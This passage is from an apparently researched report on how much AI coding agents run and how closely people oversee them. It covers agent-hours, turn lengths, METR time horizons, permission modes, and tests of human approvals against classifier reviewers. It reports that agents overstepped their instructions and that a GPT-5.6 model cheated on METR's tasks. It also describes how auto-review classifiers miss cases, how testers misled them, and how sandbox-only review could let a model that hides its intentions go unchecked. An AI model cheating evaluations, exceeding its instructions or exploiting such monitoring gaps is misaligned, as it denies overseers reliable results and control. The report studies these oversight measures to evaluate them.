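A company can also count how many agents are running at a given moment. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* put that number at about 30,000 in September 2026. Anthropic published the post to show outsiders how much AI development is done by AI systems, how well people oversee agents inside the company, and how the company divides its computing power.

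A count of agents running at one moment should be consistent with the total hours agents run over time. Anthropic had a little over 3,500 employees in October, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. At 40 hours each, they work about 140,000 hours a week, so the six-to-one ratio implies 840,000 interactive agent-hours a week. Spread evenly over the week's 168 hours, that is an average of 5,000 agents at any moment, a sixth of Anthropic's count.

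Several things could explain the difference. The count may include autonomous agents, which the six-to-one ratio leaves out. Interactive use may also be concentrated during the day. If all 840,000 hours fell within a 40-hour working week, 21,000 interactive agents would be running at once. The count may also include agents that are waiting for someone. If the ratio covers only active time and agents are active for 20% of a session, about 25,000 sessions would be open at once on average.

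These explanations have very different consequences for exposure, so 30,000 is a poor basis for estimating total agent-hours. If all 30,000 agents were active around the clock, they would produce 5 million agent-hours a week, or 36 for every employee hour. If most were waiting, or if the count came from the busiest part of the day, the total could be a small fraction of that. The count is more useful as a measure of the oversight problem at one moment. It comes to between eight and nine agents for each of the 3,500 employees, many of whom work in finance, sales or law and do not monitor agents as part of their job.

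### Twenty hours a week in Claude Code

The most widely quoted number for people outside the AI companies is in Anthropic's study of expertise, which reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week using the tool. The wording describes people's time, so the figure is closest to clock hours, but it is unclear how it counts idle time or several sessions open at once.

If the 20 hours are the time that sessions stay open, and agents are active for 20% of it as they are at Anthropic, the average user generates four active agent-hours a week. In the sessions from Zhu and colleagues' team, the model and its tools were busy for only about 8% of the time, and at that rate the average would be 1.6 hours. If the figure instead counts each hour of a person's day once, someone with several threads open could generate considerably more.

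The same study leaves non-interactive use out of its main analysis, though it describes such use as a substantial share of activity. The Codex running times exclude scripted runs, and Anthropic's six-to-one ratio excludes autonomous agents, so the published hours mostly omit jobs that run from a script or a schedule.

### Why company staff are not typical users

OpenAI's staff had unlimited usage, training and encouragement, which sped up Codex adoption and probably also increase how long they run agents. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that one Anthropic employee described an "eternal pressure" to move as fast as possible and use Claude for everything. A hospital or an insurer, by contrast, has to restrict access to sensitive records and persuade staff who may not want the tool.

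Wilmers and colleagues nevertheless suggest that Anthropic could be a leading indicator for the rest of the economy. This is reasonable, since prices are falling, products are improving, and departments at OpenAI that were late to adopt Codex caught up within months. But in spring 2026 the gap between the heaviest users at OpenAI and those elsewhere was still widening. Running hours at the 99th percentile grew by 88% among OpenAI staff, compared with 25% in other organizations.

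Staff figures are still the right ones for judging risk inside the AI companies, where an agent may have access to model weights, training code or security systems. For the wider world, they are better evidence of what people can do with agents when cost and permission are no obstacle than of typical use. Multiplying Anthropic's six-to-one ratio by the number of Claude Code customers would greatly overestimate agent activity. The ratio implies 240 agent-hours a week for each Anthropic employee, and even a customer with 20 active agent-hours a week would reach only a twelfth of that.

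## How long agents work without stopping and how large their tasks are

Published figures use three different measures of how much work an agent does between one human instruction and the next, which total agent-hours don't show. Running time is how long an agent works before it stops. The action count is the number of tool calls one instruction sets off. Human-equivalent task length is the time an experienced person would need for the same task without AI. People often confuse these measures, for example by assuming that an agent that can do "a week's work" runs for a week.

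The time a task would take a person, the number of tool calls an agent makes, and the time the agent takes to finish can change independently. In a hypothetical example, an agent makes 40 tool calls and finishes in 12 minutes a job that would take a person two hours. The model spends eight of those minutes writing, and the tools take the other four to run.

| What changes | Running time per turn | Actions per instruction | Human-equivalent length of the job |
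|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 minutes | 40 | 2 hours |
| The model writes 2.5 times as fast | 7.2 minutes | 40 | 2 hours |
| The agent stops halfway to ask a question | 6 minutes, twice | 20, twice | 2 hours |

The faster model has as many chances to do damage as before, but a person watching it has less time to notice. The question halfway through doesn't change the work, but it lets the person look at it after 20 actions.

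### Minutes before an agent stops

The most widely cited running times come from Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy. They all come from Claude Code, because Anthropic cannot link API requests into sessions. Anthropic timed each turn in interactive sessions from when the agent started working until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. Nearly every percentile below the 99th was similarly stable. But the 99.9th percentile, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026.

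Adding twenty minutes to one turn in a thousand lengthens the average turn by only 1.2 seconds, so the increase is better evidence of what the most ambitious users were trying than of a large rise in total exposure.

The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, and the 99.9th percentile was about 42 minutes when Anthropic published the study. Anthropic suggests two reasons. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February, and people returning from the holidays may have switched from open-ended hobby projects to narrower work tasks. The growth in users could explain the decline by itself. If newcomers doubled the number of turns and never ran a long one, the longest 0.1% of all turns would be the longest 0.2% of established users' turns, so the percentile would fall even if established users changed nothing. Latent Space, an AI newsletter, describes a rebound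 after Anthropic released its Opus 4.6 model.

New users can also hide growth in the average. Suppose experienced users' turns lengthen from 60 to 90 seconds while newcomers' turns stay at 30 seconds, and the experienced users' share of all turns falls from 50% to 25%:

**before: 0.50 × 60 + 0.50 × 30 = 45 seconds**

**after: 0.25 × 90 + 0.75 × 30 = 45 seconds**

The average stays the same even though the experienced users' turns are 50% longer. Anthropic reports a median, but a median can also stay flat while individual users' turns get longer. A flat median in a fast-growing product is therefore weak evidence that individual users have stopped giving agents more to do. Tracking the same people over time would show whether they have, but the published turn durations don't do that.

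Faster models also hide growth in the amount of work done per turn, because they finish the same work in less time. In early 2026 Anthropic released a mode for Opus 4.6 that generates text 2.5 times as fast as the standard mode. Subagents have a similar effect, since three of them working in parallel can finish an hour's work in about 20 minutes. If turns stay the same length while models speed up, each turn probably includes more work.

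A newer series, from spring 2026, covers Claude Code use at companies that share their data with Jellyfish, a firm that analyses how software teams work. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* puts the median turn at one minute, the 99th percentile at 27 minutes and the 99.9th at 94 minutes. The 99.9th percentile is about twice Anthropic's January peak, but the two figures are hard to compare because Jellyfish covers only businesses and counts in whole minutes, with a minimum of one. Its median turn could therefore have lasted five seconds or 50.

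Jellyfish's data give only weak support for its conclusion that newer models extend the longest runs. With Opus 4.6, the 99.9th percentile run stayed between 70 and 100 minutes. With the newer Opus 4.7, it jumped above 150 minutes during early adoption, then settled near 90 by late April, which is within the older model's range. Early adopters may have tried their hardest jobs on the new model first, which could explain the jump.

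A long turn can also contain little activity. Jellyfish examined a small sample of the longest turns and found one agent that had run for more than three hours because it was waiting for an automated build and test process. Another ran a scheduled check every ten minutes and produced no output. Jellyfish describes the longest 0.1% of turns as more productive because they produced about 20 times as many commits per turn as ordinary ones (0.404 compared with 0.020). But they last at least 94 minutes, while most ordinary turns last a minute or two, so they probably produce fewer commits per minute.

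### Actions set off by one instruction

Counting actions avoids the problems of model speed and idle time. Anthropic's expertise study covered 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Each prompt led to around ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. A typical session had about four prompts, so roughly 40 actions. The average per prompt is close to the 10.8 tool calls per turn in the sample of 43 developers described earlier, where the median was two. If the distribution is as uneven among Claude Code users in general, most prompts lead to far fewer than ten actions.

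Agents took about five actions per prompt from novices and about 12 per prompt from experts. A model rated each user's expertise in the task at hand on a five-point scale from novice to expert, based on how precisely they framed their directions, what they asked the agent to check, and whether they corrected the agent or it corrected them. A senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language therefore counts as a beginner, while an accountant who has never programmed but knows exactly which rules a script must enforce counts as an expert.

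Much of that gap reflects differences in the work. After adjusting for the kind of work, its value, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, Anthropic found that each step up the expertise scale went with 9% more actions. Experts are four steps above novices, so the adjusted gap between them is about 41% (1.09⁴ ≈ 1.41), compared with 140% in the raw figures.

The number of actions an agent takes per prompt also varies with who makes the decisions. It was about eight when users made more than 80% of the decisions about how to carry out the work, and about 16 when the agent made more than 80% of the decisions about what to do.

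When an agent takes more actions per prompt, more can go wrong before the next human message. But experts, whose prompts led to longer chains of actions, did not get worse results. Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if a classifier judged that it had achieved its goal and there was hard evidence, such as passing tests. Novices met that standard in 15% of sessions, compared with 28–33% for people rated intermediate or higher. The people who delegate the most work per instruction also seem to be fairly good at directing it.

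### How large the tasks are

An action count is still a poor measure of a task's size, since a less efficient agent may need 50 actions for a job that a better one does in 10. Johnston and colleagues instead used a model to estimate how long a person would need for tasks from a 0.1% sample of individual Codex accounts. They then calculated the share of active users who sent at least one large task in a month.

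| Estimated human time | December 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one task of over an hour | 35.4% | 70.2% |
| At least one task of over eight hours | 2.1% | 25.6% |

These estimates measure the work people requested, so a request for a day's work counts even if the agent failed at it. The model also estimated size from the wording, so if people learned to write fuller instructions, their requests may have looked larger even if the tasks were the same size.

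The phrase "at least one" creates another problem, because the share rises when people simply use Codex more. If a fraction p of requests are large and a user sends n requests in a month, then:

**chance of sending at least one large task = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

If one request in 100 is large, a person who sends ten requests has a 10% chance of sending at least one large request, and a person who sends 50 has a 39% chance, even though the mix of tasks is the same.

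The same formula can test whether heavier use explains the whole increase. If all users were alike and the mix of tasks had not changed, requests per user would have had to grow 2.8-fold to produce the rise in tasks of over an hour, which is plausible over five months in a fast-improving product. But the rise in tasks of over eight hours would have required 14-fold growth, and more if users differ from one another. A 2.8-fold increase would have raised the share for tasks of over eight hours from 2.1% to only about 6%. Heavier use could therefore account for much of the rise in tasks of over an hour, but very large tasks almost certainly became a bigger part of what people requested.

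Averages are less vulnerable to this problem, and they show slower growth. In the expertise study, Anthropic estimated what each session's work would cost on a freelance marketplace, and the average estimate rose by 27% between October and April. It rose by about 43% for building new software and about 32% for fixing software. Price is a rough measure of size, and the figures come from a different product. Still, the two studies are compatible if most tasks grew modestly while a growing minority of users began trying very large ones.

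People also tend to make their largest request first. In May, Codex users were more than twice as likely to request work that would take a person over an hour in the first message of a thread as in the fourth. Later messages mostly refine what the agent has already done. The average request size across all messages therefore understates the size of the jobs people bring to an agent.

### METR's time horizon

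Laboratory tests can supplement usage data on what people ask for by measuring what models are able to finish. The best-known measure is the time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human would take, at which an agent has a given chance of success. A model with a 50% horizon of five hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a human expert five hours.

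To calculate it, METR first pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then has an agent try each task six times. Finally it fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time:

**chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)**

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the 50% horizon, and b describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives a success rate of 50%.

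A time horizon measures the length of a task by how long it takes a person, not how long the agent runs. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer steps. Jellyfish confused the two measures when it used METR's trend to predict that agents would soon be able to run for four hours on one task. Solving 1,000 separate one-hour problems also doesn't give an agent a 1,000-hour horizon, because each task is still only one hour long.

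The human times come from people with little background in the project, much like new hires. A task that takes them two hours may take an employee who knows the code much less time.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the values in METR's data file as of October 2026.

| Model and release date | 50% horizon (95% confidence interval) | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes |
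| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes |
| GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version), April 2026 | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours |

The 80% column is more useful than the 50% column for deciding how closely to watch an agent. From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon more than doubled, while the 80% horizon rose by less than half. Even an 80% success rate is low for work that nobody will check. If the curve for Mythos Preview kept its shape, its 99% horizon would be only about three and a half minutes. This is a crude extrapolation, and METR says it would need many more short tasks to measure such high reliability accurately.

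By spring 2026 the best models were becoming too capable for the test to measure reliably. In January METR (2026) had raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but according to Metavert only five of the 228 tasks took 16 hours or longer. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, adds in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the human times for long tasks are more often guesses than measurements, and she doesn't take the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 literally.

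Cheating made time horizons even harder to measure. In June METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same agent software. Metavert reports that the model's time horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those runs out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considered none of these a robust measurement.

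In November, METR released a new version of its task set with longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks they can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The growth is impressive, but the exact level is uncertain because most of the human times in the new set are estimates, so "a week" could easily be off by a day or two in either direction.

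Some of the new tasks require judgment, and progress on these is slower. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the evaluations useful. METR still calls the level Anthropic's Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier were clearly below it.

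### Whether people allow agents less autonomy than they can handle

In its February study, Anthropic concluded that there was a "deployment overhang", meaning models could handle more autonomy than people gave them. If this is right, autonomous activity could grow quickly without better models if people loosen their control. The claim is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than it first appears.

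Anthropic's first argument is that the longest turns lengthened smoothly between October and January. If capability alone determined how long agents ran, each new model should have produced a jump. The smooth trend suggests that growing trust, more ambitious projects and product improvements also mattered. But people switch to new models gradually, and Anthropic plotted a seven-day average, which may have hidden some jumps. Jellyfish did see a jump after Opus 4.7, though it faded. More importantly, a gradual rise in trust doesn't show how much more users could safely trust agents.

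The second argument uses data from Anthropic's own staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. However, the models also improved during those months, so the staff may only have been keeping pace with them. The figures show that autonomy increased along with capability, but not that capability was going unused.

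Anthropic also contrasts METR's estimate of nearly five hours for Opus 4.5 with the 42-minute Claude Code turns at the 99.9th percentile. It warns that the two are not directly comparable, because METR measures how long a task would take a person, while Claude Code records how long the agent ran. For example, an agent working seven times as fast as a person would finish a five-hour task in about 43 minutes. At that speed, the longest Claude Code turns may already have involved tasks close to the longest the model could complete half the time.

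The median turn of 45 seconds is much further from that limit, but a short turn is not evidence that someone held the agent back. A request to change one line produces a short turn however much the user trusts the agent. To measure an overhang, researchers would need to know how often people stopped or split up jobs that the agent could have finished well alone. The best test would be to give more freedom to the agents of randomly chosen users and compare their results with those of other users.

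The gap between what agents can do and what users let them do also depends on the success rate required. Opus 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 49 minutes, meaning it was estimated to succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a human 49 minutes. An agent working seven times as fast as a human would finish such a task in seven minutes. By that standard, users who let Opus 4.5 run for 42 minutes gave it too much autonomy, at least if they didn't check the result.

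Laboratory scores also overstate performance on real work. OpenAI's November post *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how coding agents affect the company's own AI research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimates of how often agents completed research tasks without human help.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
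|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents needed help with more than half of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, even though METR's newest 50% time horizon is about a working week. The gap exists partly because an agent that asks one question and then succeeds counts as needing help. Results varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

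Real performance is improving quickly, though. In OpenAI's figures, agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than on two-to-four-hour tasks in March, so the length of task they could finish at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months. METR's current trend implies nearly a fourfold increase over the same period, which OpenAI's figures don't rule out.

These results also help readers interpret broader claims. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier post with the same main title, announced in September that the company had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Such a system could be able to do these tasks and still need help on most of them.

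Other evidence from real workplaces is consistent with this. Faisal reports that the author and investor Ramez Naam used internal data published by OpenAI and Google DeepMind to estimate 80% horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 41 times as long for OpenAI and 33 times as long for Google. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

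The case for an overhang is strongest for small, easily checked jobs, where agents rarely fail and a person mainly clicks "approve". For very large jobs, some people already ask for more than agents can reliably deliver. In May 2026, a quarter of individual Codex users in the sample requested at least one task of more than eight hours. According to Metavert, METR had put the 80% horizon of the best public models at about an hour and a half in February and March. Many of those long requests probably produced incomplete or wrong work, and the harm depended largely on whether the user checked it.

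## How often people let agents act without approval

People can check an agent's work before each action, while the agent is running, or after it finishes. Permission settings control only the first check, by determining which actions an agent can take immediately and which must wait for a person. These settings differ between products and changed a lot during 2026, so the amount of work that runs without approval depends on the product and the month as well as the user.

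### Permission settings and current defaults

Claude Code has several modes, each of which allows different kinds of action without approval. Codex combines a sandbox, which limits the files and network connections the agent's commands can reach, with an approval policy, which sets when the agent must stop and ask.

| What a person must approve | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Most edits, commands and network access | Manual mode | Read-only mode |
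| Actions outside a permitted area | Accept-edits mode | Ask for approval (default) |
| Very little, because an AI reviews riskier actions | Auto mode (default) | Auto-review |
| Nothing, but fixed limits still apply | Don't-ask mode, which refuses anything not approved in advance | Approvals off, sandbox on |
| Nothing or almost nothing, with few other limits | Bypass-permissions mode | Full access |

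Users can also list commands that the agent may always run, must always ask about, or may never run. In Claude Code, the "never" list applies in every mode.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic announced the switch from manual mode, starting August 14 for individual and Team plans. It has since extended the change to other customers. Jobs launched by a script still start in manual mode, according to Anthropic's current documentation. Because nobody is there to answer a prompt, Claude Code refuses any action that needs approval unless the developer has arranged for that approval in advance.

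OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that, by default, Codex can read files, make edits and run commands in the project folder without asking, but needs approval to use the network or edit files elsewhere. Codex recommends read-only mode for folders without version control, where changes are harder to undo. In the desktop app, users must enable Auto-review and Full access in the settings before they can select them, according to OpenAI's *权限*, a Chinese-language help page on permissions. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Permission Hardening*, reports that in August OpenAI retired a stricter policy that required approval for every command that could change something.

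The test-fixing job from the first section needed three approvals in Claude Code's manual mode. In auto mode, the edit is made without review because it is inside the project folder, and a classifier reviews the two commands that run the tests. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try something else. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In Codex's default mode, the edit and both commands would run in the sandbox without approval or review, as long as the tests didn't need the internet.

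Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, gained a similar option in November. *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) describes a model that approves routine actions, blocks those it classifies as unsafe and refers uncertain ones to the user.

### Most actions never needed approval

Even when users leave approvals on, agents take most actions without asking. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI. 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and ran without approval. The other 720 would have interrupted the user in the default mode. Auto-review approved 713 and rejected seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the rejections and stopped to ask after the other three.

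Auto-review cut the number of interruptions from 720 to three, but the default mode would have asked a person to approve only 7.2% of the actions. Giri and Raina found that the agent in Kiro asked for permission before 15.8% of tool calls in one week of interactive command-line sessions.

These low percentages are not alarming in themselves, because many of the other actions only read files or make edits the user can easily undo. A sandbox limits how far damage can spread, but it doesn't check whether an action is a good idea, so an agent could stay inside the project folder and still delete a day's unsaved work.

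### Auto-approve and interruptions by experience

In Anthropic's February 2026 study, people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full auto-approve in roughly 20% of sessions, and those who had reached 750 used it in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

These figures compare users with different amounts of experience, so they don't show that auto-approve use doubled over time or that individual users changed their habits. Suppose 100 people start using an agent, and 20 always auto-approve while 80 never do. If all 20 stay but 50 of the others quit, the share who auto-approve rises from 20% to 40%, even though nobody changed a setting.

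This kind of selection could have a strong effect here. The study included only people who had signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time Anthropic published it had averaged about five a day, which few casual users do. Claude Code also asked for approval by default, so some of the difference may come from users finding a setting they would have liked from the start. Growing trust is a plausible part of the explanation, and Anthropic points out that the share rises gradually with experience, but the data cannot separate the effect of trust from the effects of selection and of users finding the setting.

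Anthropic's August post has newer figures, for June 2026. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in bypass-permissions mode. That is within the February range, but the two figures can't be used to show a trend because the June figure covers users at all levels of experience and counts only the mode in which sessions started. Kiro's equivalent setting was on at the start of 13.4% of sessions.

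Many Claude Code users had also loosened approvals without turning them off. By June, 62% had either used bypass-permissions mode or told the agent not to ask again about a shell command. Among active command-line users, 49.5% had written a rule that approved some commands in advance. About 5% of users allowed any command outright, and another 43% had rules that Anthropic considers practically equivalent. With such rules, the agent could run nearly any code without approval even in manual mode.

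Auto mode suspends the broad rules, which complicates comparisons with manual mode. A user who switches to auto mode may see slightly fewer prompts but also have commands checked that previously ran unchecked.

For several important quantities there seems to be no public figure:

- Anthropic has not published the share of customers' sessions that run in auto mode since it became the default. Inside the company, "almost every single person" uses it, according to staff whom Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, interviewed.
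- OpenAI has not published how many outside users choose each Codex mode. Trębacz and colleagues report only that Auto-review accounted for a majority of tokens in the Codex desktop app within OpenAI in April.
- Neither Cursor nor GitHub appears to have published the share of sessions in which its users let agents act without approval.

Auto mode doesn't ask a person to approve each action, so it counts as auto-approve here. The February range of 20% to 40% is therefore probably too low for Claude Code today.

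### From sessions to actions

As with hours, a share of sessions can badly understate the share of actions. Suppose that 40% of sessions run on auto-approve and contain 50 actions each, while the rest contain 10. In 100 sessions, the agents take 2,000 actions on auto-approve and 600 with approvals on, so 77% of actions run on auto-approve. In general, if s is the share of sessions on auto-approve, and those sessions contain r times as many actions as the others:

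**share of actions on auto-approve = s × r / (s × r + 1 − s)**

The table applies the formula to both ends of the February range.

| Share of sessions on auto-approve | Same length (r = 1) | Twice as long | Five times | Ten times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 33% | 56% | 71% |
| 40% | 40% | 57% | 77% | 87% |

The value of r is unknown. People have good reason to turn off approval prompts for long jobs, which prompts interrupt most, and this would make r larger than one. But they may also turn them off for throwaway projects where mistakes don't matter, and those sessions could be short, which would lower r.

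The formula also wrongly assumes that a person approved every action in the other sessions. If one in six of those actions triggers a prompt, close to Kiro's rate, people approve only 100 of the 2,600 actions in the example. About 96% then run without approval, compared with the 40% estimated from the session count. Most would be harmless reads and edits, so this percentage doesn't measure how much danger people are in.

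### Whether supervision has moved or thinned

Experienced users approve fewer actions but interrupt more often. Anthropic concludes that they supervise differently, letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong rather than checking each step in advance as new users do. They may instead be supervising less, and interrupting more for some other reason.

One such cause is longer turns. If a new user's turns average 10 actions and an experienced user's average 18, then interrupting 5% of the new user's turns and 9% of the experienced user's both amount to one interruption per 200 actions. These turn lengths are hypothetical, but Anthropic's study of expertise found a proportionally larger gap between novices and experts in a task (five and 12 actions per prompt). Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder jobs, which need more human input.

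In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, people most often interrupted the agent to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). The next most common reason was that the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Smaller groups interrupted because they already had enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their requirements. None of the five most common reasons was specifically to stop something dangerous, though some of the corrections may have done so. Interruptions are therefore good evidence that people follow the agent's progress, but weaker evidence that they would catch a harmful command.

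Among Anthropic's staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 in August 2025 to 3.3 in December. If people had only replaced approvals with interventions, that number should have risen or held steady. But the agent's success rate on hard tasks doubled, which suggests that there was also less to correct.

The quality of supervision depends on the share of mistakes that people catch. Suppose the agent made nine mistakes per session in August and staff caught 5.4 of them, or 60%. If better models had cut the mistakes to 5.5 by December, 3.3 interventions would still be 60%, and supervision would be as good as before. If the agent still made nine, staff would be catching only 37%. The doubled success rate makes a drop in mistakes the more likely explanation, although a model judged success and might have missed the same errors that people did.

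*SWE-chat* reports that users interrupted the agent in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns in its Claude Code sessions, a rate that stayed stable over time. They pushed back more often, after about 46% of prompts, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting that something had failed. Pushback was nearly as common in sessions where the agent wrote over 99% of the committed code as in the others. The developers had all chosen to publish their session logs and may be more careful than most.

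When Claude Code presents a plan before starting work, users reject it 39% of the time, compared with 3% for individual permission requests. The gap is partly because a plan contains more to disagree with, and a rejected plan may need only a small change. Still, it suggests that people engage more with the direction of the work than with single commands. *Agentic Autonomy Levels* (Osmani, 2026) describes the same pattern from an engineer's point of view and attributes it to approval requests all feeling alike, whatever they are for.

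The evidence suggests that people still check what the agent plans to do and what it has produced, but pay much less attention to the actions in between. CodeReport Global's survey of 203 coding-agent users, *AI Coding Agent Permissions* (2026), reports that 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code still often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely.

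Checking the result works well for a wrong calculation or a broken button, but less well for damage that leaves no visible trace in the product. In *SWE-chat*, an automated scanner found 0.47 security weaknesses per 1,000 lines in code from sessions where the agent wrote nearly everything, compared with 0.12 in code people wrote themselves. The projects may differ in other ways, but frequent pushback evidently did not remove the problem. Reviewing the final code also cannot undo a leaked password or a deleted database.

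Agents have the most opportunity to act without approval during long turns. Jellyfish Research counts a turn as low-supervision if a person was active for at most 30% of it. By that definition, 83% of the longest turns had low supervision, compared with 9% of turns below the 90th percentile for length. The measure exaggerates the contrast, because one minute of typing is half of a two-minute turn but about 1% of a 94-minute one. It also does not count watching without typing as activity.

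### How much protection approvals gave

Users approve 97% of permission requests in both Claude Code and Kiro. If they approve requests without reading them, removing the approval step reduces safety only a little. But the approval rate alone doesn't show whether they read the requests, because careful users would also approve 97% if that share were harmless. An experiment is needed to find out whether people notice the harmful ones.

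Anthropic commissioned a study with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, whereas auto mode blocked the same commands in 937 cases (89%). The testers caught six that auto mode missed, so using both together would have raised the total only to 943.

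Testers also refused a smaller share of dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but the later group may also have been less careful from the start, because people who click through quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner.

The testers risked little because the code and the computer weren't theirs. Developers working on their own company's database would probably refuse more than the testers' 13.6%. But to match 89%, they would have to refuse several times as often as the testers did, and keep doing so for hours while trying to finish real work.

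Data from actual use also favours auto mode, though less decisively. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. People choose their own mode, so the gap may partly reflect differences in the work they do. Both percentages are much higher than the rates for ordinary use because they cover only flagged sessions.

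Automated checks can also miss unauthorised actions. In tests described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier version of the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. In these misses, it usually detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as having the user's consent. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed change doesn't authorise overwriting the project's history. Anthropic called switching to auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who had been reviewing every action carefully.

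OpenAI's reviewer has similar limits. It caught 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions, and Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers misled it. It also reviews only actions that would leave the sandbox, so a model that hid its intentions could do harm inside the sandbox without triggering a review.

Most of this evidence comes from companies that want people to use their agents for longer. Willison accepts that people are bad at approving repeated requests, but wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results, especially on attacks that hide malicious instructions in material the agent reads. The case against requiring approval for every action is now strong, but the evidence that classifiers can replace a careful person on high-stakes work is much weaker. Anthropic still recommends human review for major changes to live systems.

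### When the agent stops to ask

An agent can also involve a person by asking a question. In the February study, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and the gap widened as tasks became harder. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
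| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before taking an action | 11% |

Only about one in nine stops was a request for approval. The others still gave the user a chance to look at the work, but they happened when the agent lacked something it needed. Those may not be the moments of highest risk, since an agent that is confident but wrong has no reason to stop.

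*SWE-chat* found far fewer questions. Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted it, whereas in Anthropic's study it asked more often than users interrupted. Open-source developers may give clearer instructions than other users, the newer models may ask less, or the two studies may have defined "clarification" differently. Because the results differ so much, they don't reliably show how much oversight agents' questions provide.

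In February, Anthropic described an agent's own decisions to stop as an important kind of oversight. Its current documentation says that auto mode nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, unless the user's instructions call for them. Auto mode, the new default, removes most permission requests and probably some of these questions too.

### Tool calls through Anthropic's API

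The evidence so far covers coding tools with built-in approval systems. Businesses that build their own agents on Anthropic's API design their own controls, and the best evidence on those controls is Anthropic's sample of 998,481 tool calls.

About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. About 73% appeared to involve a person in some way, but this is much weaker than approval, because someone who typed the original request may count as involved even if they never saw the action. The 73% figure is an upper bound, since the classifier could mistake a message the agent was moderating for human involvement. At least 27% of the calls, or about 270,000, therefore had no apparent human involvement.

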